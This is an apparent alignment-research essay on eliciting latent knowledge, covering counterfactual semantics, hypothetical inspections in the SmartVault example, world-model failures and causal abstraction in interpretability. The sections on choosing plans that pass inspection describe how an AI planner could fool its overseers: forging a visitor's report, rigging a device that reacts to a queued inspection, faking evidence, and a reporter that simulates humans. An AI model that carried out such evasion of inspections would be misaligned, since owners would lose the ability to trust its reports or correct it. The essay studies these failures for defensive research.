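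Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, prefers to allow a small violation of the laws of nature. He asks what would have happened if Richard Nixon had pressed a button that launches nuclear missiles. The world he counts as closest to the actual one is identical to it until shortly before Nixon presses the button, when a "tiny miracle" makes a few extra neurons fire in his brain. After that the laws hold, and the missiles launch. A world where Nixon pressed the button without a miracle would differ from ours even in the remote past, perhaps by a lot.

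Lewis ranks the criteria for how close one world is to another. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of law, followed by matching perfectly over as much of space and time as possible, and then avoiding small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. Lewis therefore doesn't allow a second tiny miracle to stop the launch signal, because the button-press would still leave fingerprints and memories, and the match would be only approximate. In the vault case, the ranking permits a miracle that makes neurons fire in a guard's brain at noon, but not another that keeps the thieves' lookout from noticing her.

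This doesn't fully settle which of the three inspections to use, though it seems to favour those that begin with a last-minute impulse, which are more likely to be silent. Lewis allows a short transition before the event, so that a match, for example, has time to reach the striking surface, and he says the transition may go in a variety of ways. The guard might set out without a word, or she might first tell a colleague whom the thieves can overhear. The clerk might click on the feed instead. Each takes a tiny miracle at about the same time, and Lewis's ranking gives us no weights for them.

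If we keep the laws and change the past, we get different inspections. In the original vault example, guards go in only when the alarm rings, so if they had gone in today, the alarm would have to have rung. If we weight the days when it rings by frequency, the inspector finds the diamond with probability 1/3, the same as we got by conditioning.

Lewis accepts that people sometimes reason this way. For example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, so if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thinks either answer can be right in a suitable context, but that we normally hold the past fixed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues likewise think the two kinds of counterfactual suit different tasks. Backtracking is useful in diagnosis, when we want to know what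 must have gone differently. The owner wants to keep today's facts about the diamond and vary only whether someone looks, so the standard reading suits her better.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows how to move smoothly between allowing and forbidding backtracking by choosing which variables to hold fixed. If we hold the alarm and the diamond fixed at noon, we exclude the reasoning that led to 1/3. But to do this in the predictor's graph, we would first have to find the alarm and the diamond there.

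In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) rejects Lewis's preference for miracles and argues that we should keep the laws and let the past differ very slightly all the way back. Lewis worried that small differences would soon grow into large ones. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories of physics are continuous, so if the past is finite, a world that starts close enough to ours will stay as close as we like for as long as we like. Nearly everything we ordinarily say about the past would still be true there.

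This argument doesn't carry over to the Game of Life, where a cell is either alive or dead and no difference can be smaller than one cell. But a past there can differ from the actual one in a distant place, instead of by a very small amount. Influences travel at most one cell per step, so we could imagine an extra object that started far away and reaches the guard at noon. Until then, the vault's history would match the actual one exactly without breaking any rule, although the counts would differ in the squares the object crossed.

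Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, objects to the ranking itself. Suppose Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. Lewis needs it to be much harder to erase this event with a miracle afterwards than to prevent it with one beforehand, but Elga argues that a tiny miracle afterwards is enough. If we shift a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and run the laws backwards, the molecules no longer move in the precise way needed to return the egg to its shell. We get a past in which Gretta never cracked the egg and a cooked egg had been sitting in the pan. Everything after 8:05 still matches the actual world, so Lewis's ranking doesn't reliably keep the past fixed.

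Elga's method needs laws that we can run backwards. We can't run the Game of Life backwards, because an empty patch may have been empty one step earlier or may have held a lone cell that died. But the inspection definition doesn't depend on deriving a fixed past from a ranking. Lewis himself says that for ordinary questions about a particular time, it works well to stipulate that the past stays the same until shortly before that time. We make the same stipulation when we apply a do-operation to the noon grid.

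Others try to avoid the choice. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) offers a theory on which, had you chosen differently, the laws would have held and the universe would still have begun as it did. *Special-science counterfactuals* (List 2022) argues that a world can be deterministic in its basic physics while the future remains open at the higher level where we usually ask such questions. In the Game of Life, for example, people who see only counts and objects find that something Active may or may not turn Stable at the next step, even though the cells leave only one possibility. Similarly, the everyday facts about the vault may leave open whether a guard goes in at noon, in which case we can suppose she does without also supposing a miracle or a different past.

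List's approach suits the owner's way of thinking, but it requires us to ask the question at her level of description, and her graph leaves out what the predictor knows. To include that knowledge, we would have to say which states of the cells count as the same everyday situation, including which states count as a guard going in.

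## Inspections the predictor already accepts as inputs

The SmartVault's predictor already takes a sequence of actions as an input. Suppose one of those actions lights a lamp in the guardroom, and guards have orders to inspect the vault whenever the lamp comes on. Developers can then set "a human inspects" to 1 by adding that action to the sequence. They don't have to search the predictor's internal quantities for an inspector or write one into a grid of cells.

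### What an input makes easier

Say the owner wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault at noon. The developers give the predictor everything the sensors recorded up to noon, followed by the action that lights the lamp. The predictor forecasts the next recordings, including those from a microphone at the vault door, where guards say what they found. The developers can listen to the forecast as they would to a real recording, so they don't have to find the report inside the predictor either.

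Lighting the lamp is one definite event, so it also specifies which inspection we mean. In the predictor's own graph, "a human inspects" could happen in many ways, and we had no basis for weighting them. Whether the guards then go in noisily or quietly is a consequence of lighting the lamp that the predictor can forecast from what it knows about the day. Thieves may still react to the guards, and guards may still miss a fake.

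Conditioning and intervening also give the same answer here. They gave different answers in the original vault because the alarm brought the guards in. Christiano and colleagues draw the action sequence at the top of the predictor's Bayes net, and the predictor forecasts by conditioning on it. If nothing in the model causes I, the probability of any course of events that includes an inspection is P(I=1) multiplied by a factor for everything else. Conditioning divides by P(I=1), while the do-operation replaces it with 1, so both leave only the other factor. For example, suppose the lamp lights on 1% of days regardless of what is happening, and the probability of a report of "present" when it is lit is 0.9. The probability of a lit lamp and a report of "present" is then 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. Conditioning divides this by 0.01 to give 0.9, and the do-operation also gives 0.9.

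The inspection can't have affected anything the sensors recorded before noon, because the lamp hadn't come on yet. But if the evidence also covers the afternoon of a day when nobody went in, we need Pearl's three steps again.

The inspection definition is strongest when the predictor already accepts the inspection as an input. This case requires no translation, and developers can check the predictor by lighting the lamp on some days and comparing its forecasts with the results.

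### Guards who know something the predictor doesn't

An action that has no causes in the model can still have causes in the world. The predictor learned what follows an inspection from logs, and people had reasons for ordering the logged inspections.

Suppose that guards used to light the lamp themselves when the alarm rang, and that the predictor sees the camera and the lamp but not the alarm. With the frequencies of the original example, if the camera shows a diamond and developers add the lamp to the sequence, the predictor forecasts a report of "present" with probability 0.5. But the diamond is there on 900 of the 950 days when the camera shows one, so if the developers really lit the lamp on a random one of those days, the probability would be about 0.95.

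That error makes the vault look more dangerous than it is, and the opposite error is worse. Suppose guards go in only to show visitors the diamond, and only after a pressure plate under the stand indicates that it is there. The predictor can't read the plate. Since the guards find the diamond on every logged visit, the predictor forecasts "present" with probability 1 whenever the camera shows a diamond, including on the 50 days when thieves have taken it.

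*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this mistake in sequence models, which predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. In its smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew beforehand. The model learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

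Now the model chooses a box itself, at random because it has no information about where the prize is. If it conditions on its own choice as it would on the expert's, it predicts with probability 1 that the prize is in the box it picked. The right probability is 1/2. The location of the prize caused the expert's choice but did not influence the model's, so the model's choice is not evidence about the location. Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions and avoid them by treating the model's own actions as interventions.

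They also simulate a gambler choosing among five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best machine picks it 60% of the time. A model of the expert then plays twenty rounds without that knowledge. When it treats its own past choices as evidence, it settles on a wrong machine in two runs out of three. When it treats them as interventions, it ends up mostly on the best machine in all three. Three runs only illustrate the point, but it is clear how the error arises when the model treats an early random choice as if someone who knew the best machine had made it.

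In the vault, the predictor treats a lamp that developers add for no particular reason as if an alarmed guard had lit it, even when the lamp is an input. Ortega and colleagues note that engineers who build controllers normally treat an action as an outside setting that selects one probability distribution from a family, which gives the right answer. That holds only if each distribution in the family describes what the action causes. If the predictor learned its family from the guards' logs, the distribution labelled "lamp on" describes days when the alarm rang.

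Collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't help. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events would come from experts who acted on hidden information. But the problem disappears if the predictor's inputs include whatever the people ordering inspections saw. In the example with the boxes, conditioning and intervening agree once the model is given the prize's location. They may also nearly agree if the observations reveal most of the hidden information. A planner that sends guards in based only on the predictor's inputs therefore creates no hidden cause. Deciding when to inspect by flipping a coin doesn't create one either.

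Giving the predictor access to the alarm keeps it from relying on a misleading frequency. But the guards never went in when the alarm was quiet, so the logs contain no inspections on quiet days, and the predictor has no frequency to use for the days the owner most wants to ask about.

### Inspections that nobody has tried

The vault's predictor is a world model, the machine-learning term for a model that predicts how its surroundings change under different actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that several models can fit the same recorded data perfectly and still predict different results for actions that weren't taken. According to the survey, this risk is especially acute for actions far from those that people or machines took while collecting the data.

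Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, tested how well current world models cope with such actions. In one of their tasks, Push-T, an agent has to push a block to a target position. Recordings of experts show an agent that is far from the block almost always moving towards it. A model can therefore predict these recordings well while ignoring the action it receives, by forecasting whatever the expert would usually do next. If π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in situation s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the true probability that s′ follows, the model in effect learns

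T^π(s′ | s) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s), summed over the actions a

The sum becomes an integral when actions vary continuously. The supplied action doesn't appear on the left-hand side. In the vault example, such a predictor would forecast a normal, quiet afternoon with nobody at the door, even if the sequence includes the lamp.

Nam and colleagues started from four standard tasks and built eight variants, with 400 recorded episodes of each. Every position and action in a variant also appears in the original recordings, but many combinations are rare there. In Avoid-T, for instance, the agent has to stay away from the block. The researchers trained each model only on the original task and tested it on both the original and the variant. To separate errors about physics from errors in reading images, they also tested models that received the objects' true positions.

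Even with the true positions, prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand in variants that required precise contact with objects. In variants where the agent moved through free space, errors grew far less and sometimes shrank. Nam and colleagues also varied the action while holding the situation fixed, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. It changed less where the experts' behaviour was most one-sided. They caution that a small change isn't necessarily wrong, but the pattern fits a model that partly ignores its input.

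They also describe a case where untried combinations are safe. If each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, and the training data cover those variables well, a model that has learned each part correctly can combine them in new ways. Inspections might fit this case. The guard's walk depends on the corridor, and what she sees depends on the stand and the light, so a predictor could forecast an inspection on a quiet day even if its training data contained none. A rigged vault fits less well, because the guard's footsteps may set off machinery that never moved during training.

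Driving models face a similar problem because recordings of real traffic contain few crashes. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) found that earlier models tended to predict safe outcomes even for dangerous steering. They trained their model on about 4 million web clips and 85,000 recordings with labelled actions, then added 88,000 clips from a driving simulator. Some of the simulated cars had random steering and speed, which would correspond to lighting the lamp at random in the vault.

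On 540 recordings from a dataset the model had not seen, Yang and colleagues measured how far the car's path in the predicted video strayed from the path they had specified. A rival model, Vista, scored 1.89. Theirs scored 1.18 without the simulator clips and 0.86 with them, against 0.58 for the real video. The added clips helped, but careful human drivers had taken all of these paths. For hazardous actions, Yang and colleagues asked people which model's video looked more realistic and followed the specified path better, and people chose theirs by a large margin. People can judge whether a car appears to leave the road as instructed, but the vault's owner has no such check, because a forecast of a fooled inspector may look realistic to her.

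Questions about a particular day raise a further difficulty. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses the example of a boat in an unknown current. Before the trip, a model can only average over the currents the boat might meet. After the trip, we can ask where the same current would have carried the boat had it steered differently. The paper proves that a model trained only on what happened can't answer this by itself. It proposes a correction, which starts from the actual outcome and adds the difference between the model's forecasts for the two actions:

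estimated outcome = actual outcome + (forecast for the other action − forecast for the actual action)

If the current pushed the boat three metres further left than forecast, the correction assumes it would have done so on the other course too. The correction works to the extent that the hidden disturbance and the action don't interact.

An inspection is close to the worst case for this method, because the diamond affects the microphone's recording only if someone inspects. On a day when nobody goes in, the microphone records silence, exactly as forecast, so the correction adds no information about the diamond. The predictor has to get any information about that day from other evidence, such as the motor log.

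*WhatIf* (2026), which concerns robots handling objects, adds that separate forecasts for separate actions may differ for reasons other than the action. If developers forecast the afternoon once with the lamp and once without, thieves may appear in only one forecast. The paper recommends using Pearl's three steps so that every action is tried in the same inferred situation.

### Cameras that aren't there

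John Maxwell proposed asking the predictor about sensors that nobody has installed, as well as actions that the vault can carry out. This plan, which appears in the Alignment Research Center's post of counterexamples, trains a model on descriptions of real sensors and then gives it descriptions of missing ones. The hope is that a human who sees many of these predicted readings is more likely to notice tampering.

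The description has a different place in the causal graph from the lamp. Lighting the lamp causes an inspection, but typing a description of a sensor doesn't install one. In training, an installed sensor caused both the description and the readings. So if the owner types the description without installing a sensor, a predictor that reasons correctly about causes would forecast no readings. The owner wanted to intervene on the sensor, but the predictor has no input for that. This is one way to understand the concern in the post that the model will treat the description only as a clue about whoever typed it.

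Maxwell answered in the comments under the Alignment Research Center's post. He expects the failure to be fairly obvious, since a predictor that returns static for a missing camera is much easier to catch than a human simulator. He also thinks developers can train it away, because they control the data. His method uses doctored recordings:

1. A camera films the whole vault while there is no microphone on the wall.
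2. The developers mount a microphone and record with it.
3. They train the model to predict the sound from the earlier film, in which the wall is bare.

A model that predicts no sound because there was no microphone now gets a higher loss than one that predicts what a microphone would have picked up.

Maxwell suggests a similar trick for tampering. A robot arm damages a microphone so that it can't hear footsteps. The developers replace it with an identical new one, someone walks past, and they splice the two recordings together with a warning signal where the tampering took place. A model that expects the damage to silence the footsteps gets a higher loss. In effect, the splicing trains the model to predict a sensor that nothing in the vault can affect. The earlier way to obtain such an inspection was to hold the diamond at its natural value, which required finding a variable for the diamond.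 Maxwell's method would instead teach the model by example.

The Alignment Research Center replied that the model might learn to predict the process that produced the examples. A model that predicts what developers would splice in gives the same answers as one that predicts what a microphone that can't be tampered with would hear, as long as the developers can stage and repair the tampering. The two models may differ on a tampering method that the developers don't understand. The Center therefore considers it about as hard to train a model to answer "what would an ideal sensor show?" as to train it to answer "what is actually going on?".

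Maxwell also suggests asking for the result of a calculation rather than asking what a camera would have seen. For example, developers could ask what image file would result if light passing through a pinhole at one set of coordinates fell on a plane at another. This question doesn't refer to an object that isn't there, and people easily answer similar ones. But the predictor still has to connect "light" and "coordinates" with its own variables. These words may be easier to translate than "diamond", at least if the predictor's model resembles our physics.

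Another option is to keep the model from learning which sensors exist. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this is practical for an intelligent model, which can hardly learn much about human civilisation without learning that people can build microphones. A camera that nobody can see or touch also conflicts with almost everything else the model has learned.

The same difficulty came up in a contest for solutions to ELK. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a plan to train a model on judgments from increasingly careful overseers, label each judgment with its overseer's number, and then ask for the judgment of an overseer whose number is far higher than any in training. According to the post, a model is likely to behave badly when it gets a number that the real process could never have produced, or could have produced only by accident.

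### Choosing plans that pass inspection

If the predictor forecasts every inspection perfectly, the owner will want to use its forecasts to choose plans, and doing so will change which plans she ends up with.

Suppose a large set of candidate plans includes 1,000 that keep the diamond safe, 9,000 that lose it in a way a guard would notice but the camera wouldn't show, and 10 that lose it in a way neither would detect. The rest visibly fail on camera. If the planner picks at random among plans that look good on camera, the diamond is safe about 10% of the time. If it also requires a forecast that the guard will report the diamond, 1,010 plans remain, and about 99% of them are safe.

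Now suppose better thieves arrive and only one of the 1,000 safe plans still works. The 10 plans that fooled the guard still do, so the diamond is safe in only 1 of the 11 plans that pass, or about 9%. Tests against the weaker thieves would not have revealed this.

A planner that ranks plans instead of just filtering them may do even worse. A visitor who inspects a real diamond in poor light might report "present" with probability 0.98, while a forged report can be worded in advance to read "present" with probability 1. The search would then prefer the forgery even when a safe plan is available. Christiano and colleagues say they worry most, among the ways a human visitor could fail as a sensor, about the vault incapacitating the visitor and writing the report itself.

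Christiano and colleagues' two objections to relying on extra sensors apply here as well. The first is that an elaborate enough plan could defeat the sensors. They would work only if the AI's plans happened not to be good enough, and Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case. The second is that the AI's owners could need to keep adding sensors endlessly, while the AI searches for ways to fool its owners and withholds information they need.

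The first objection matters less to someone who doesn't need the inspection to work in the worst case. If fooling a guard is much harder than protecting a diamond, the inspection may be good enough for years. The Alignment Research Center set aside contest entries that added or strengthened sensors partly because it is generally interested in situations where nobody can prevent tampering. That choice of what to study is little evidence of how often such situations occur.

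Hypothetical inspections make extra sensors much cheaper, because a developer can ask what a thousand guards would report without paying any of them. But the search can favor plans that fool each inspection that counts towards their score, so the second objection applies to imagined inspections as much as to real ones.

In some situations, no inspection would help. The Alignment Research Center imagines tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with replicas. If someone broke an egg there, the machines could imitate the sound of the shell cracking and quickly make a yolk.

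Even a simple inspection can go wrong because adding it changes the plan. The post describes an AI that first commits to its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if it departs from them. Suppose a plan to remove the diamond includes such a device, and the device can read the whole action queue in advance. If the developers add the lamp to the queue, the motors stop, the diamond stays in place and the guard reports it present. The developers then approve the original plan, without the lamp, and the AI removes the diamond. To avoid this, they would have to make the lamp a separate input that nothing in the vault can read in advance.

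The owner could let another AI design the inspection, hoping to expose a hidden problem. But an AI that gets credit for producing alarming evidence might fake it. One possible test is to look for the shortest sequence of actions that makes something look wrong, assuming that exposing old tampering is quicker than faking new tampering. The post gives a counterexample in which tampering for 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. If N = 1 is enough to fake a problem, faking one in an honest vault takes 110 steps. With N = 10, the original tampering takes 200 steps and exposing it takes 10, so the test works. With N = 200, the tampering takes 2,100 steps and exposing it takes 200, so the heavily tampered vault looks safer than the honest one.

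Another response is to use some inspections only as checks and not for scoring plans, so that fooling them doesn't raise a plan's score. In the example with the stronger thieves, the planner would choose a plan by its camera forecast, and a forecast of a guard's report would usually expose a bad choice. The protection weakens if the owner keeps rejecting plans until one passes, because the guard's forecast report is then helping to select the plan.

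The Alignment Research Center doubts that developers can keep such checks separate. A reporter trained on human judgments might learn to predict the readings of every sensor, including those held back, and answer with what a human would conclude from all of them. The reporter might also need little computation to work out where the extra sensors are. In the comments, Maxwell sketched a workaround that he called half-baked. Developers would train the scoring model to give a second sensor priority over all other evidence about the area around it. Whenever they scored a plan, they would feed the model a fixed recording from that sensor in which nothing happens. Fooling the real second sensor would then not change a plan's score, so the search would not favour plans that did so.

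## Matching the human's graph to the AI's by causal abstraction

The human's graph has a variable for the diamond but lacks the predictor's knowledge, and the predictor's graph may have no such variable. Causal abstraction is a way to use both graphs by pairing a detailed causal model with a coarse one so that matching interventions have matching effects. If the predictor's graph could be paired with the human's in this way, we could set I to 1 in the human's terms and still get an answer that used all of the predictor's knowledge.

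### Two maps and one requirement

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give a definition that much later work builds on. It starts with a detailed model, a coarse model and a list of the interventions each one allows, and it needs two maps between them:

- τ takes each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one. For a gas, it might take the motions of all the molecules to a temperature and a pressure.
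- ω takes each allowed intervention on the detailed model to an allowed intervention on the coarse one. It might take a certain change in the molecules' motions to "heat the gas".

The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed detailed intervention i,

τ(detailed probabilities under i) = coarse probabilities under ω(i).

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the coarse model with it. Both must give the same probabilities.

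The map ω has to meet two more conditions. Every coarse intervention needs at least one detailed counterpart, so that the coarse model doesn't include interventions nobody could carry out. And if one detailed intervention adds a step to another, their coarse versions must be related in the same way. Rubenstein and colleagues show why the second condition is needed, using two detailed variables, X₁ and X₂, and a coarse variable for their sum. X₁ is always 1 unless someone changes it. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting X₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second step only adds to the first in the detailed model, but in the coarse model it would have to replace setting the sum to 1 with setting it to 0.

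The cholesterol example fails the main requirement because ω maps two ways of reaching the same total cholesterol to the same coarse intervention, even though they can have opposite effects on heart disease.

### A guard and a clerk

As a small example, suppose the predictor's graph for the vault has four variables: where the diamond is (on the stand, in a thief's bag or abroad), what the camera feed shows, who looks (nobody, a guard or a clerk) and what message reaches the owner. The guard walks to the stand and reports accurately. The clerk reports what is on the feed, and thieves have taken over the feed so that it always shows a diamond.

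In the human's graph, R is 1 exactly when I and D are both 1. The obvious τ sets D to 1 if the diamond is on the stand, I to 1 if anyone looks, and R to 1 if the message is "present". It does not use the feed. Sending the guard and telling the clerk to look both become do(I=1).

| Who looks | Diamond | R if we intervene, then translate | R if we translate, then intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | on the stand | 1 | 1 |
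| Guard | in the bag | 0 | 0 |
| Clerk | on the stand | 1 | 1 |
| Clerk | in the bag | **1** | **0** |

The last row breaks the requirement, and no other rule for R would fix it. The guard and the clerk both give I=1 and D=0 on a theft day, but the rule would have to give "absent" for the guard and "present" for the clerk. A random rule fails too, because the two interventions would need different probabilities. Dropping D from the coarse graph and keeping only I and R doesn't help either, because do(I=1) would still have to give two different results on the same day.

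If we leave the clerk out of the model, the two routes agree everywhere. So the requirement is of some use here, because it reveals two ways to realise "a human inspects" that the owner might have thought interchangeable.

Unfortunately, it also lets us leave out the guard, keep the clerk, and let D be 1 when the feed shows a diamond. The message is then "present" exactly when the clerk looks and the feed shows a diamond, so R is again 1 exactly when I and D are both 1. The human graph therefore fits the same predictor in two ways. On a theft day, the guard's version gives D=0, while the clerk's gives D=1, which is the human simulator's answer.

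### Tightening the definition

The fewer interventions we allow, the easier it is to satisfy the requirement. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an extreme example with two completely unrelated models. Each has only one possible setting of its background conditions, and the only "intervention" allowed is to do nothing. Each model then counts as an exact transformation of the other.

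They tighten the definition in stages. The match must hold whatever the probabilities of the detailed background conditions, so nobody can make a bad pairing pass by choosing convenient probabilities. τ must reach every coarse state, and it determines ω. A detailed intervention counts as do(I=1) only if τ maps the detailed states it leaves possible to all the coarse states with I=1 and no others. In one example, 99 voters form three groups of 33, and the coarse model records only each group's total. Fixing a single voter's vote has no coarse counterpart, because it restricts the group's total without fixing it.

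A *strong* abstraction also requires that every possible coarse intervention has a detailed counterpart. In a *constructive* abstraction, the detailed variables also fall into separate groups, one for each coarse variable and perhaps one that τ ignores. D then depends only on the variables in its own group. The guard's and the clerk's versions of the vault are both constructive.

The first of these changes matters most for the inspection definition, which depends on a counterfactual. Rubenstein and colleagues compare probabilities across whole populations and leave counterfactual reasoning for later work. Beckers and Halpern's stricter version usually adds a third map, from detailed background conditions to coarse ones, and requires the two routes to agree for each background condition separately. This lets us carry Pearl's three steps from one model to the other. We use the evidence to revise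 the probabilities of the predictor's background conditions, translate those conditions into the human's graph, set I=1 there and read off R. On a day when the motor log contains the telltale sequence, this gives the correct 1/6, even though the owner can't read the log.

A good pairing would provide what neither graph could provide alone. But τ plays the same role as the direct translator's map c, which Christiano and colleagues did not know how to specify precisely. Causal abstraction at least provides a test for candidates for c, though it is unclear how many wrong candidates would also pass.

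### Swapping activations between inputs

Trained neural networks don't come with labelled variables, so researchers guess at a simple algorithm that a network might be following, then search the network for parts that behave like the algorithm's variables. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the main method for this. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) restates Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction for this purpose. Geiger and colleagues have since proposed causal abstraction as a general theoretical foundation for studying networks' inner mechanisms.

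One of their test tasks gives the network two pairs of objects. It should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. On A, A, B, C, the correct answer is no, because only the first pair matches. We then run the network on D, E, F, F, where the first pair doesn't match, and record its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. If some of those activations encode whether the first pair matches, copying them into the run on A, A, B, C should make the network behave as though neither pair matched and answer yes.

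A concept may be spread over many activations that also help encode other things. To handle this, a later version of the method, distributed alignment search, first converts a layer's activations into new coordinates with a reversible function, the alignment map. It then swaps some of the coordinates, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the alignment map to make the network's answers after a swap agree with the algorithm's. The score is the share of swaps on new examples for which the answers agree.

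The definition allows this kind of change of coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an abstraction carries over when we re-express the detailed model through a reversible translation. This seems to help ELK, because a predictor's variables could look very strange and still support the human's graph. But it also means that the definition gives no reason to choose one set of coordinates over another.

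Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the four-object test to see how much the scores depend on the alignment map. Their network had three layers and a hidden size of 16, and it answered more than 99% of ordinary questions correctly. With linear maps, which could only rotate or reflect the coordinates, the scores fell substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a flexible non-linear map, itself a ten-layer network, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The drop under linear maps therefore does not show that the network has finished with the two separate comparisons by the third layer.

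They then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. With the most flexible maps, they still scored above 80%.

### Almost any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues also prove a theorem. If there is no limit on how complicated the alignment map can be, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
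2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions matter most, because they allow a match that is due more to the map than to the network. Roughly, because each layer preserves the input, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and compute for itself whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. And because each layer can produce any output, the map can turn the swapped coordinates back into activations that yield whatever answer the algorithm requires.

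The theorem, like the experiments, covers only swaps that use values actual inputs can produce. "Every algorithm" also means only every algorithm that gives the same answers as the network when nobody intervenes. The second restriction does little to address the worry in ELK, which is about two ways of thinking that agree on everything humans can check.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments with language models go beyond the theorem, because some of the models couldn't do the task. The models had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is Juana. The algorithm's one inner variable records the order in which the names appear. Of the four sizes tested, only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the algorithm could be aligned with all four. It aligned perfectly with untrained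 models of every size, and less well with the two smaller models after training.

The 410-million-parameter model began to answer correctly after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer alignment map gave near-perfect scores throughout training, including at step zero. Taken at face value, those scores would mean that the model was following the algorithm long before it could do the task.

For the four-object task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. No map scored much above 50% on it, although the theorem implies that a suitable map exists. They suspect that their maps were too small. In tests on the language models, scores were low for names that weren't in the maps' training data. They describe the theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited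 data or that it would work on new inputs.

### Two meanings for the same variable

The vault has a simpler version of this problem, which arises even without a complicated map. Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment between a given pair of models is not unique. The variable D illustrates what that can mean.

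Suppose we know which of the predictor's states count as a guard glancing at the stand, and which count as her report. We still have to find D, and the only thing we vary is whether she goes. Over 1,000 days, thieves take the diamond on 100. On 20 of those they leave a fake, which passes a glance with probability 0.7. If a guard went in every day, we should expect these reports:

| | Reports "present" | Reports "absent" |
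|---|---|---|
| Diamond there | 900 | 0 |
| Diamond gone | 14 | 86 |

In the human's graph, R is 1 exactly when I and D are both 1. If D means "a diamond is there", that rule is wrong on the 14 days when a fake fools the guard. If D means "a guard would report a diamond", the rule is right by definition on all 1,000 days. A search for the best match would therefore choose the second meaning, which is the wrong one.

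If inspectors were perfectly accurate, the two meanings would fit equally well and give the same answers. They give different answers only on days when someone fools the inspector, and on those days the wrong meaning fits better.

The owner might add the guard's mistakes to her graph, so that a guard reports "present" in 14% of thefts. The intended meaning now fits exactly. "A guard would report a diamond" no longer fits, because under that meaning the guard never makes a mistake. But other wrong meanings still fit. One could label any 14 of the 900 days when the diamond was there as "gone", and the 14 days with successful fakes as "there". The numbers in the table would stay the same, so these labels would fit just as well as the true ones.

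*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) makes the same criticism of exact transformations in general. The definition lets one rearrange the values that τ assigns to equally probable states, even if the rearrangement makes no causal sense. The paper adds that allowing only a few interventions weakens the connection between the two models. In one example, the same τ fits two coarse models, although one lacks a causal link that the other has.

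### Making the owner's sentences true

Logicians have a more general version of this worry. An interpretation of a language assigns each word something to refer to, and a sentence is true *under an interpretation* if things are as the sentence says when we read its words that way. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation. If we train a reporter by rewarding it for making the owner's sentences come out true, it only needs to find one such interpretation, and the predictor contains plenty of material to build one from.

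Suppose the owner answers "is the diamond there?" with yes or no for ten scenes, and the predictor has a million internal features that are each either on or off. If the features behaved like independent coin tosses, each would match all ten answers with probability 1/1,024, and about 977 would match by chance. "The diamond is there" could then refer to any of them, including one that tracks whether the guardroom heater is on.

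With 30 scenes, we would expect only about 0.001 accidental matches, so more answers help if each word must refer to a single feature. They help far less if a word may refer to any combination of features, because a lookup table can then match any set of answers as long as no two scenes produce the same pattern. The second assumption in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, that different inputs never produce the same activations, has the same effect.

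Causal abstraction doesn't avoid this problem. It requires the pairing to get interventions right as well as what actually happened, which makes the test harder, but the test is still whether the interpretation makes certain sentences true. "If a guard went in, she would report a diamond" is one of those sentences, and we have just seen a wrong meaning of D that makes it true every time.

Even a perfect structural match may not settle what the variables refer to. If the predictor tracks two vaults with identical machinery, we could swap every variable for the first vault with its counterpart for the second. All the arrows and rules would still match, but the first vault's owner would get accurate answers about the diamond in the second. This swap is easy to rule out because each vault has its own camera and we know which camera is which. Ruling out a wrong match is harder when everything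 we can label stays the same and only the meaning of D changes.

### Simple maps

The most popular restriction is to allow only simple alignment maps, usually linear ones. The theorem doesn't apply to these, and they gave more believable results in the experiments. As the 410-million-parameter model learned its task, the score with a linear map rose roughly in step with its performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model encodes the relevant information linearly, but they can't support the intuition with a formal argument. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even with linear maps, part of the score may have come from the map rather than the model.

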